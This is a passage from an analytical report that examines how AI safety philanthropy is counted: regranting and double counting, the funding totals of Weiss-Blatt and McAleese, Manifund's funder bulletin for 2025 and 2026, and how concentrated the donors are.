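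Amounts can also change long after a funder first posts them. Open Philanthropy updated the 2021 CHAI grant in April 2024, more than three years after the award. McAleese's $11 million may be the old amount, or he may have rounded down. The amount changed much more for a smaller grant that paid for interns at CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers. An older Open Philanthropy page lists $500,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists $1,050,000 for the same grant, with a note that the amount changed in May 2025. Two people who downloaded the database a year apart could therefore get different totals for the same past year.

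Analysts can reduce the problem by saving dated copies of each database and comparing yearly totals recorded the same length of time after each year ended. For example, they can compare the 2025 total as of January 2026 with the 2024 total as of January 2025. Both totals will be too low, but the growth rate between them will be more reliable.

### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has published some of the largest totals. Her October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion. That figure combines past grants, transfers between affiliated organizations and plans for 2026, so it is neither an annual figure nor a record of money spent.

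Her earlier counts had a narrower scope. In her Techdirt review of the year, *2023*, she reported that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. The main funders were Open Philanthropy, SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the LTFF. The article excludes near-term concerns such as fairness and privacy, in wording almost identical to McAleese's. The two counts therefore probably share much of their data, so neither confirms the other.

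She later raised the figure by adding the FLI gift. In a post on X, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she said that two summaries of $500 million and $883 million had omitted FLI's $665 million. She put the new totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. More than half of the $1.1 billion was a single cryptocurrency gift, most of which was still unspent.

That detail got lost as the number spread. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) summarized her finding as donors having "collectively poured more than $1 billion" into efforts to study or reduce existential risk. Readers would naturally assume that organizations had received and spent the money.

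Weiss-Blatt acknowledges some of the difficulties in her new map. She leaves out $868.4 million as overlapping or uncertain, about 23% of everything she found. Including it would raise the total to about $3.75 billion. The exclusion is sensible, but the remaining $2.879 billion still includes transfers and plans. A plan as large as Coefficient Giving's for 2026, over $1 billion, would make up more than a third of that total.

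Real grants account for some of the almost sixfold increase in her totals after 2023, since Coefficient Giving's broad figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. Much of the rest may come from including different kinds of sums, so the totals don't establish that funding grew that much. Past funding may also have been higher than the total, because the $868.4 million she set aside may include some real grants.

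The map is still useful for finding organizations and connections that a search of one grants database would miss. An analyst could look up the original grant for each entry and record its date, its payment period and whether the money has arrived. The $2.879 billion is a fair total, on Weiss-Blatt's definition, for the money that has moved through these organizations or that they plan to move. It is not comparable with McAleese's $111 million for 2024, and it does not show how much anyone spent on lobbying or research.

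A report by the Bull Moose Project, an American political group, separates money spent from money pledged, but its totals are too broad to measure AI safety funding. According to the New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the report says a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy calls the Post's account deceptive. Moskovitz and Tuna have given more than $4 billion to all causes, with the largest share going to global health, so the $5.9 billion very likely includes a great deal for things like malaria prevention. The report's own figure for donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations combined is $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

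## Counting the same dollar twice

Regranting inflates a total because every funder lists the money as its own grant. If a donor gives $100 to a regrantor, which gives it to a researcher, the two grant lists add up to $200, although the researcher has only $100 to spend. With another regrantor in between, the lists would add up to $300.

To correct the total, an analyst subtracts the money that moved between funders:

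*net total = all funders' outgoing grants − transfers between counted funders*

With two regrantors, the grants add up to $300 and the transfers to $200, which leaves the $100 that reached the researcher. The net total is the money that left the group of funders that year. If a regrantor holds some of its income until January, the formula counts that money in the year the regrantor grants it.

The analyst should subtract a transfer only if both funders are in the count. If the count includes the donor but not the regrantor, the $100 appears only once, and subtracting it would remove the researcher's grant from the total.

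### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million in 2023. The LTFF made $6.67 million in grants that year, and about two-thirds of the money went to AI safety. That comes to about $4.4 million, slightly more than the $4.3 million he uses himself. His $46 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants presumably leaves out the transfer, since he removed such transfers from his chart. In millions of dollars:

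| | Transfer left in | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Open Philanthropy to the LTFF | 3.1 | 0 |
| LTFF's AI safety grants | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Total | 53.5 | 50.4 |

Leaving the transfer in overstates the total by $3.1 million, or about 6%. If the LTFF spent all its income, and spent every donor's money in the same proportions, about $2.1 million of the $3.1 million went to AI safety and $1.0 million to other causes. The uncorrected total counts the $2.1 million twice and wrongly includes the $1.0 million. Subtracting only the double-counted $2.1 million would leave the total $1.0 million too high.

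The total is overstated by $3.1 million however the LTFF spent Open Philanthropy's money. The LTFF's spending only affects how much of that is double counting and how much is money that went to other causes. If all of Open Philanthropy's money went to AI safety, the whole $3.1 million was counted twice. The LTFF gave only about $2.2 million to other causes, so at least $0.9 million of Open Philanthropy's money must have gone to AI safety and been counted twice.

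The LTFF was probably spending its income, at least in the first half of the year. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) reports that the fund granted an average of about $1 million a month from March to May. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for about one more month.

The $3.1 million itself is less certain. Good Ventures lists $3.15 million for EA Funds, which Open Philanthropy recommended in February 2023. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* records another $3.37 million in May, and Good Ventures lists $5.03 million in December, bringing the total to about $11.5 million. All three awards also supported EA Funds' running costs and its Infrastructure Fund, which backs projects for the effective altruism community, and Good Ventures does not give the LTFF's share. McAleese's $3.1 million could be the February award. If so, it includes money for the Infrastructure Fund and leaves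 out whatever the LTFF received from the two later awards.

In mid-2023 Open Philanthropy offered to match small donors' gifts to the LTFF two for one, up to $3.5 million. According to a note under *EA Funds organisational update*, donors had used up the match by 21 December. If Open Philanthropy paid for the match that year, the match alone came to more than $3.1 million. But EA Funds put Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding at about 45%, and the same share of the LTFF's 2023 grants would be $3.0 million. So $3.1 million is probably about right for the Open Philanthropy money that the LTFF passed on in 2023, but too low for what Open Philanthropy awarded it.

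This uncertainty doesn't have to affect the net total, because an analyst can remove every award to EA Funds from Open Philanthropy's list, whatever the amounts, and count the LTFF's own grants instead.

Before subtracting the three awards, the analyst needs to check that they were in the list. Open Philanthropy classed all three as community-building, not as AI safety, so a list of only the grants labeled AI safety would already exclude them. Subtracting $3.1 million anyway would give $47.3 million for the two funders, which is $3.1 million too low.

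### Longer and less visible chains

The LTFF is a fairly easy case because nearly all of its money goes out again as grants. BlueDot Impact, which has trained people for AI safety work since 2022, is harder because it receives money from Coefficient Giving and began making its own grants in 2026. Its spending on courses belongs in the total and only the money it grants to others is a transfer, but a general-support grant doesn't specify how much will go to each. The deduction can't exceed BlueDot's own grants, which it expects to reach about $4 million in 2026. Even if Coefficient Giving paid for all of them, that is under half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit that year.

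The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors and makes some of its grants through Manifund, a crowdfunding platform. One payment could therefore be counted three times, as a donor's gift to AISTOF, as an AISTOF grant and as funding for a project on Manifund. Manifund publishes its grants, so an analyst can look for AISTOF's contributions there and remove them. Overlap between donors' gifts and AISTOF's grants is harder to remove. AISTOF has raised about $30 million over three years but hasn't reported how much of this it has passed on, and some of its donors may already be in the count.

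Lightcone Commons has the longest chain of transfers. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's grantmakers, announced it in 2026 with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and others. The LTFF had received money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. A dollar from Moskovitz could therefore go through Open Philanthropy to the LTFF, then to Lightcone Commons, and then to a researcher. Three funders would list that dollar, so an analyst would have to subtract two transfers. Lightcone Commons is due to announce its first recommendations on 23 October 2026. Until it makes those grants, the money donors have given it adds nothing to the net total.

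Tallinn's giving is especially easy to count twice because he pays for several funds. He was the main funder of both SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which planned to give away $5 million in its first round. McAleese included Lightspeed's grants in his SFF figure, so adding Lightspeed as a separate funder would count them again. Adding Tallinn's total giving to the grants of SFF and Lightcone Commons would also count money twice.

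Gifts from small donors can also be counted twice. The LTFF is one of the funds that Giving What We Can suggests to its members, so some of the $1 million a year that McAleese attributes to those members is already in the LTFF's grants. An analyst who counts the LTFF's grants should add only what the members give elsewhere.

The formula doesn't work for most of the money that Longview Philanthropy influences. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, who pay the recipients directly, so there is no transfer through Longview to subtract. But Longview reports the sums it has directed, and a donor's foundation may list the same grants as its own. The analyst has to choose between Longview's total and the donors' lists, or match the grants one by one. Coefficient Giving's work with outside donors raises the same problem. Longview expects to direct far more in 2026 than the LTFF or Manifund ever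 granted in a year, so this overlap could be much larger than theirs.

Longview also acts as an ordinary regrantor through its own funds, including one for frontier AI. Some of its own grants appear in a tax return for its American arm. The return, as reproduced by Siviq, lists $18,843 to the AI Objectives Institute for work on AI governance in Europe, and $892,714 in grants to recipients in Europe overall.

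Some payments between funders should stay in the total. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* describes four grants, dated December 2023 and totaling about $4.02 million, for Longview's operating costs. That money pays for staff and offices, so it won't appear again as a grant from Longview, and subtracting it as a transfer would remove real spending. Whether grantmakers' salaries count as AI safety funding is a separate question, and only part of the $4.02 million could count because Longview also works on other causes.

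### Transfers between sectors

Adding the NSF's whole $20 million program to Open Philanthropy's grants counts Open Philanthropy's $5 million contribution twice. Subtracting $5 million from either figure corrects the worldwide total, but the division between public and private money is right only if it comes out of the NSF's figure. Otherwise, the government is credited with $20 million, a third more than the $15 million it paid.

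McAleese's 2024 table includes the NSF's full $10 million for that year, and he doesn't mention removing Open Philanthropy's share. His series may therefore count up to $5 million twice. The two entries would probably fall in different years if Open Philanthropy approved its share before the NSF made the awards.

Company money can also go into a government program. Business Today reports that OpenAI promised $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. This brought the fund to more than £27 million, or $34 million at Business Today's exchange rate, so OpenAI supplied about 22% of it. Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant, so an estimate could count the same $7.5 million three times, as company funding, British government funding and a grant from Renaissance Philanthropy.

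OpenAI's contribution would be hard to trace to particular projects because it funds additional projects chosen through the institute's existing process. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million each. The practical solution is to subtract $7.5 million from the program's total and enter it separately as company money. An analyst who wants only a worldwide figure can use the program's full total and omit OpenAI's grant.

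Companies' grants overlap less with the usual estimates of their internal safety spending. McAleese's $32 million for companies covers only their own teams, so an analyst can add grants to outsiders, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, without counting them twice. If companies published their own safety budgets, however, those totals might well include the grants.

### Counting at the donor, at the recipient or in between

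If records were perfect and recipients spent their money at once, analysts would get the same total wherever they counted. In the 2023 example, the total is $50.4 million whether they count the money primary donors supplied for AI safety, the grants listed after the deduction, or the money recipients received. Real records have gaps at every stage, so the methods give different answers.

Counting each dollar at its primary donor avoids double counting, because every dollar has one original owner, but that owner is often impossible to identify. About half of the LTFF's money came from direct donations, many of them small, so a list of large donors would miss perhaps $2 million of its AI safety grants in 2023. Large gifts can be just as hard to trace. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an AI-generated profile that needs checking against the tax return, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation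 and the National Philanthropic Trust as major funders of the Center for AI Safety. Both manage donor-advised funds for other people, so treating them as primary donors would obscure who gave the money, and would count it twice if one of those people were already on the list.

A donor may also not know what the money paid for. An analyst who counted Open Philanthropy's 2023 awards to EA Funds at the donor level would have to guess how much of the $11.5 million went to AI safety. The LTFF's managers chose which projects to fund, so their list is a better guide.

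Counting at the final recipient means adding up the budgets of the organizations that do the work. This comes closest to measuring how much work the field does in a year, and it includes work paid for by anonymous donors. In Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), the investor Nathan Benaich wrote that 11 major American safety organizations would spend $133 million in 2025, an average of about $12 million each. Benaich's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) came out on 9 October, so the figure was partly a forecast. His essay doesn't name the organizations or explain where the budgets came from, which makes the total hard to check or update.

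Eleven organizations are also a small part of the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts 45 organizations doing non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. McAleese's rule of thumb is that an employee costs about twice their salary. If the average salary were $100,000, which is only a guess, those staff would cost about $98 million a year. Some of them may work for Benaich's 11 organizations, and others work outside the United States, so adding the two sums would not give a total for the field. But the $133 million very likely leaves out a good deal of spending.

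Coefficient Giving's broad figure for its own AI grants in 2025 was $351 million, more than two and a half times Benaich's total. The figures differ partly because some of those grants last several years, and some went to universities, foreign organizations or security work that Benaich's list of 11 American organizations would leave out.

Recipient totals can also count money twice, because organizations pay each other. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists work in 2025 for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to build a software engineering benchmark. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, would have spent METR's payment on its own staff. Adding the two budgets counts that money twice, so the analyst should subtract it, as with a transfer between funders. The same correction applies to the expenses of any organization that makes grants, because Form 990 treats grants to others as expenses.

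A recipient's budget can also include work that no safety funder paid for. Epoch AI lists research for Sequoia Capital Global Equities and consulting for Bridgewater, both investment businesses. It has also worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind on projects including a mathematics benchmark and model evaluations. An analyst who adds Epoch's whole budget to an estimate of companies' spending could count some of the money from OpenAI and Google DeepMind twice if the estimate already includes it.

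Totals compiled from recipients are least reliable for very small grants. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that the LTFF paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024, an average of about $38,000 each. Many small grants go to individuals, who don't publish tax returns. Twenty-five of the fund's grantees, who received $790,251 between them, asked for their public reports to be anonymous. The LTFF's own total includes these people, but a survey of organizations' budgets would miss most of them.

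Adding up the funders' lists and subtracting transfers between funders is usually the best of the three methods for estimating total philanthropic funding in a year. It captures small grants, and the last funder in a chain generally has the clearest idea of what the money is for. The analyst still has to count every funder's grants at the same stage, such as recommendation or payment. The LTFF's managers recommended $6,290,550 over the 11 months that Zhang and colleagues cover, 17% more than the fund paid out, so mixing recommendations with payments would distort the comparison.

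The method corrects only for transfers the analyst knows about, so any hidden transfer leaves the total too high. Missing a funder makes it too low. The larger the deduction, the more the total can depend on the analyst's judgment about what to exclude. In the 2023 example, the deduction was about 6% of the uncorrected sum. Weiss-Blatt's exclusions came to about 23%, so a mistake in sorting them could change her total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

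## What philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and planned for 2026

The most complete list of current philanthropic funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the crowdfunding platform Manifund keeps revising. The version of 1 November 2026 covers 13 funders, whose listed amounts add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Giving grew quickly in 2025, but much of the fivefold increase over McAleese's $111 million for 2024 comes from counting more funders and more kinds of grant. The tripling from 2025 to 2026 is probably closer to the real growth in giving, though it still depends on what funders do in the last two months of 2026.

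### The thirteen rows

Manifund tries to count only each funder's AI safety grants, and warns that its numbers are often guesses from public information. In millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Post by a senior employee |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
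| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Funder's stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Job posting |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Funder's forecast for its first round |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | One year of a multi-year commitment |
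| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 | Money left when the LTFF closed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Astralis, a British nonprofit, pools money from more than a dozen donors and spends it mainly on Asia and Europe. The GTR fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the technology investor Jan Beckers set up with his sister.

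The totals have changed less than the figures for individual funders. In mid-2026 the Bulletin's figures added up to $541 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026, excluding two funds whose figures had no clear year. Since then Manifund has cut Longview's 2026 figure by $150 million, added $100 million for Astralis and more than doubled SFF's figure. These changes happened to cancel out, so the stable total is little evidence that it is reliable.

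The two funds without a clear year were AISTOF and the LTFF. In mid-2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put the LTFF's usual giving at around $6 million a year and noted that the fund had posted no grant updates since early 2024. The current version lists only $1.2 million for 2025, from 20 grants. The fall seems to be real, because although EA Funds' public database is missing about 120 LTFF grants from over the years, it matches EA Funds' own payout chart exactly for 2025.

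Several of the 2025 figures include money for other causes. SFF recommended $34.3 million that year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the recipients by their websites' descriptions and puts AI's share at 86%, about $30 million. Macroscopic's $30 million matches the figure for all its grants on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page, and Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and projects on reason and democracy.

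Longview has published three figures for the money it directed in 2025. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts the total at over $50 million, including work on nuclear weapons. A staff member wrote later that year that it was over $60 million, and a job posting in August 2026 put it at over $75 million. Manifund uses the $60 million figure and rejects the $75 million one because it covers all of Longview's giving, but both figures do. The $60 million may still be about right for AI alone, since it includes other giving but leaves out the end of the year.

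The 2025 column omits some funding. Astralis says it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and it probably deployed some of that in 2025. Manifund mentions the eight grants FLI made that year, worth $7.1 million, but leaves them out of the table.

### What Coefficient Giving's billion covers

In 2026 Coefficient Giving used the figure of $1 billion for two different things. Its spring hiring page, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, uses it for the whole global catastrophic risks division, which funds biosecurity as well as AI. In May, while recruiting for the same jobs, the head of its AI governance team used it for AI alone. He expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises (Muehlhauser 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Manifund's figure comes from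 his post.

According to the September post, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026. The post listed biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year, up from $65 million in 2025 and $30 million in 2024. The $1 billion therefore covers AI alone, and may be a slight underestimate.

Two other $1 billion figures are easy to confuse with this one. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces that Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. The OpenAI Foundation also plans to give $1 billion, across several causes. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in total in 2026. AI and biosecurity would take at least $1.15 billion of that,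 leaving at most $850 million for everything else, so the GiveWell commitment presumably covers more than one year.

By September, Coefficient Giving looked likely to meet the AI target. It committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant to two, including the grantmaker who investigated it. One $10 million grant, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

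Staff time is still the main limit. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams, so $1 billion is about $23 million per person. The hiring page put the average at more than $10 million a year. Muehlhauser wrote that when the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have granted usually stays in an account for another year.

A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five organizations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF moves millions of dollars with temporary evaluators who work for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that an organization can have a funding gap for other reasons, such as wanting money from other donors, having extra projects that fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or waiting for a renewal. He also said that his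 team spends much of its time designing new projects and finding founders for them, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. Both may be right, since Coefficient Giving could probably have spent more, sooner, by giving existing groups larger grants, but it preferred to spend its staff's time on new ones.

Part of the growth may come through investments. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither has a financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. According to the charity, whose website Manifund cites, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. If a grants list includes both the cash invested and the donated shares, an analyst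 should count only the part of the cash that pays for AI safety work, because the shares are a gift to global health.

### The other plans for 2026

Manifund's $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is the least well supported of the large figures. Observer (2026) reports that in March the foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026. Its AI resilience program covers the safety of AI models, but also biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million of grants in that program. The $250 million is nearly twice that amount and a quarter of the $1 billion, but Manifund doesn't explain whether it based its estimate on either figure. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

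The foundation's $1 billion target also counts approved agreements, not payments. By late September it had approved more than $750 million across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million. If a quarter of the payments were for AI resilience, that would be about $50 million, and model safety would have received only part of it. Still, $50 million would be far more than the $7.6 million that, according to Observer, the foundation paid out for all purposes in 2024. The 2024 total included $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at Berkeley.

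Longview's figure has changed the most. For the mid-2026 edition, Manifund used a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Manifund doubled the $177 million increase and rounded the result to $350 million. This assumed that the second half of the year would match the first, though a few large gifts can dominate a donor adviser's total. It also assumed that all the new money was for AI and that none of it was older giving that Longview had only just added.

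Manifund's figure for Longview is now $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. If the running total was accurate, Longview had almost reached that target by June. Longview has since said only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The true figure could be well above or below $200 million.

On its grants page, Macroscopic says it plans to give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, which would be more than three times what it gave in 2025. In an August job posting, Astralis said it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. It also set a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, so "mobilized" may include money that Astralis has raised but not yet granted. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (Astralis Foundation, 2026) invites proposals for a joint program between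 Astralis and Macroscopic of around $10 million, which both funders could include in their totals.

SFF recommended $63.1 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its own forecast of $14 million to $28 million. In one of the round's three tracks, it recommended $31.2 million after estimating $2 million to $4 million. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder for this round and supplied $29.0 million. Tallinn supplied the other $34.1 million, almost exactly what SFF recommended in 2025, so nearly all of the growth since then came from Moskovitz.

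Published recommendations can change. SFF's total for the round fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement. In October, SFF withdrew a recommendation because of public statements by the recipient, who had already received a smaller grant from it.

Most of the small rows are softer than they look:

- Lightcone Commons expected about $45 million from its first round, but by 1 November it had not published any results. One recipient, the prediction market Manifold, had announced a grant of $275,000.
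- AISTOF's $40 million is well above the $25 million for 2026 in Trace, a database that Manifund also runs.
- Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's research foundation, closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had not announced any winners by November, so part of its $20 million may fall in 2027.
- Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR fund in mid-September, over three to seven years. The $10 million is a typical year's share, and the fund is unlikely to have granted that much by December.
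- The Transformative AI Fund's $4 million is roughly what the LTFF had left when it closed. Most of that is going out through Lightcone Commons, so it is already in the row above.

BlueDot, by contrast, had made $9.15 million in grants by 1 November, more than double the $4 million it had expected for the year.

The total falls to about $1.5 billion with lower figures for four of the large rows: the $130 million the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing in June, the $60 million Astralis had mobilized by August, and the amounts Longview and Macroscopic gave in 2025. Longview and Macroscopic will probably give more than they did in 2025, so $1.5 billion is a reasonable low estimate for 2026 commitments, provided Coefficient Giving reaches its target.

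Plans can also fail completely. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund believes the money never materialized, and the announcement is no longer on the Navigation Fund's website. If so, any estimate that counted the pledge as funding would be too high for every year since.

### The break between 2024 and 2025

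McAleese's table lists Coefficient Giving at $63.6 million for 2024, and the Bulletin lists it at $409 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is the sum of two public grant lists, $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from its GCR Opportunities Fund. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, so the latter fund isn't limited to AI.

Coefficient Giving's own broad figures, $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, make it possible to separate growth from changes in the count. The rest of the gap between the two tables comes from which funders each one includes:

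| Step from 2024 to 2025 | $ millions |
|---|---|
| McAleese's total for 2024 | 111 |
| Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants, counted broadly | +104 |
| Growth in Coefficient Giving's broad figure | +183 |
| Other grants in the two lists that Manifund uses | +58 |
| Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, absent from McAleese's table | +115 |
| SFF, Manifund and the LTFF together | +24 |
| NSF, FLI, company-backed grants and others, absent from the Bulletin | −29 |
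| Bulletin's total for 2025 | 566 |

Only $183 million (40%) of the $455 million increase is clearly growth under an unchanged definition. The $104 million comes mostly from adding security and field-building, though some of it may be 2024 grants that Coefficient Giving posted after McAleese counted. The four funders new to the table gave more in 2025 than McAleese's total for 2024. Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF were operating before 2025, so only part of their $115 million can be growth.

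SFF's apparent growth also comes mostly from a change in what is counted. McAleese's $13.2 million for 2024 covers only AI safety grants. SFF's website now lists $41 million for all causes that year, about twice the all-cause total McAleese found, perhaps because it includes gifts outside the main round. By SFF's own figures, its giving fell in 2025.

A fairer comparison uses funders with figures of the same kind for both years:

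| Funder | 2024 ($ millions) | 2025 ($ millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, broad figure | 168 | 351 | +109% |
| SFF, all causes | 41 | 35 | −15% |
| Longview, all causes | about 30 | 60 | +100% |
| LTFF, all causes | 5.4 | 1.2 | −78% |
| FLI | 5.0 | 7.1 | +42% |
| Total | 249 | 454 | +82% |

Longview's 2024 figure comes from its statement that giving more than doubled in 2025. Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences are missing because they have no comparable figure for 2024. The result depends mostly on Coefficient Giving. Relabeling existing programs as AI work could explain some of its growth in AI grants, but probably not much, because its total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. That is an increase of at least $333 million, enough to cover $183 million of new AI grants without taking money from other causes.

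Philanthropic funding therefore rose by roughly 80% in 2025, faster than the average of about 50% a year over the previous decade but much less than a fivefold increase.

### Large grants and missing entries

The 80% increase was in commitments. Spending grew more slowly because Coefficient Giving has been making larger grants that last several years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a three-year grant of $28.7 million in September 2025, which was most of what FAR.AI raised from all its funders that year. BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and Smith reports $36 million for Redwood Research that November. Together these three grants equal about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's $351 million.

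Grants are larger still in 2026. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient Giving describes grants of more than $70 million to Redwood over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. Epoch's grant is more than double what it received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years. The Redwood and Epoch grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but fund only about $58 million of work a year.

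If Coefficient Giving's commitments of $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion are each spread over three years, like the earlier awards, they would pay for about $506 million of work in 2026, or half of the $1 billion figure. They would pay for another $450 million of work in 2027, even if Coefficient Giving approved nothing new that year.

Payments by the main donors also appear to lag behind grants. Coefficient Giving directed around $800 million in 2025 on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz alone, while Forbes India reports that the couple gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Their fiscal year may not match the calendar year, but multi-year grants would produce a gap in this direction.

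Late posting, by contrast, makes the totals too low. In mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's two public lists showed $287 million for the year, less than Coefficient said it had committed in August alone. An analyst using only the lists would have concluded that its AI giving was running behind 2025, when it was on course to nearly triple. Manifund found that the lists were missing the Resolution grant, the latest Redwood grant and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, which together account for $240 million.

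The 2025 total on the GCR Opportunities list fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, probably because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants. The AI fund's list totals $324 million for 2025, still less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports for its AI work. The $351 million is the better figure for 2025 because Coefficient Giving used the same definition for 2024 and 2026 and could include grants it hasn't published.

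### Rival totals for 2025

The Bulletin's total for 2025 falls from $566 million to about $503 million if Coefficient Giving is counted at $351 million and SFF's AI grants at $30 million. Adding FLI raises it to $510 million. The remaining rows probably overlap little, so about half a billion dollars is a reasonable estimate of what philanthropic funders committed to AI safety, broadly defined, in 2025.

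One projection of funding to 2030 starts from $220 million for the whole field in 2025. That is too low to be a full count of commitments on the broad definition, because Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million. It could be about right on a narrower definition. Coefficient Giving's technical grants came to $157 million, and adding the Bulletin's figures for SFF, AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the LTFF brings the total to about $224 million, though the match may well be a coincidence. The $220 million could also be a fair estimate of spending in 2025, since much of what funders committed that year pays for later years.

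Policy work accounts for much of the difference between narrow and broad counts. Coefficient Giving's governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to its hiring page. The $351 million probably includes policy, although the September post describes it only as technical safety, security and field-building. The technical grants and the governance team's grants add up to about $297 million, which leaves a plausible $54 million for everything else. If the $351 million excluded policy, Coefficient Giving's AI total would be at least $491 million, well above the $409 million in both public lists.

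Trace is not an independent check on these numbers. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across all years, and by 1 November the total was $3.5 billion. Some of the increase must come from older grants that Manifund had recently added. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, and when funders don't report their grants, Manifund fills the gaps with its own guesses. Individual grants make up only 9% of the money recorded in Trace for AISTOF. The Bulletin cites Trace for AISTOF's $15 million in 2025, so their agreement on that figure adds no evidence.

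## How few donors supply the money, and what the public record misses

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of every recent total. It gave 57% of the money McAleese counted for 2024 and 72% of the money in Manifund's Bulletin for 2025. Its planned giving makes up 54% of the total Manifund expects for 2026.

The largest funder's share leaves out how the rest of the money is divided. Economists often add a second measure, the effective number of funders:

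*effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of every funder's squared share)*

The effective number of funders is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the money. It is 10 for ten equal funders, but only 1.2 for eleven funders if one supplies 90% of the money and the other ten supply 1% each. For 2024, Coefficient's squared share is 0.572² = 0.327, and the squared shares in the other eight rows of McAleese's table add up to 0.034. The effective number is therefore 1 ÷ 0.361, or about 2.8.

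| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
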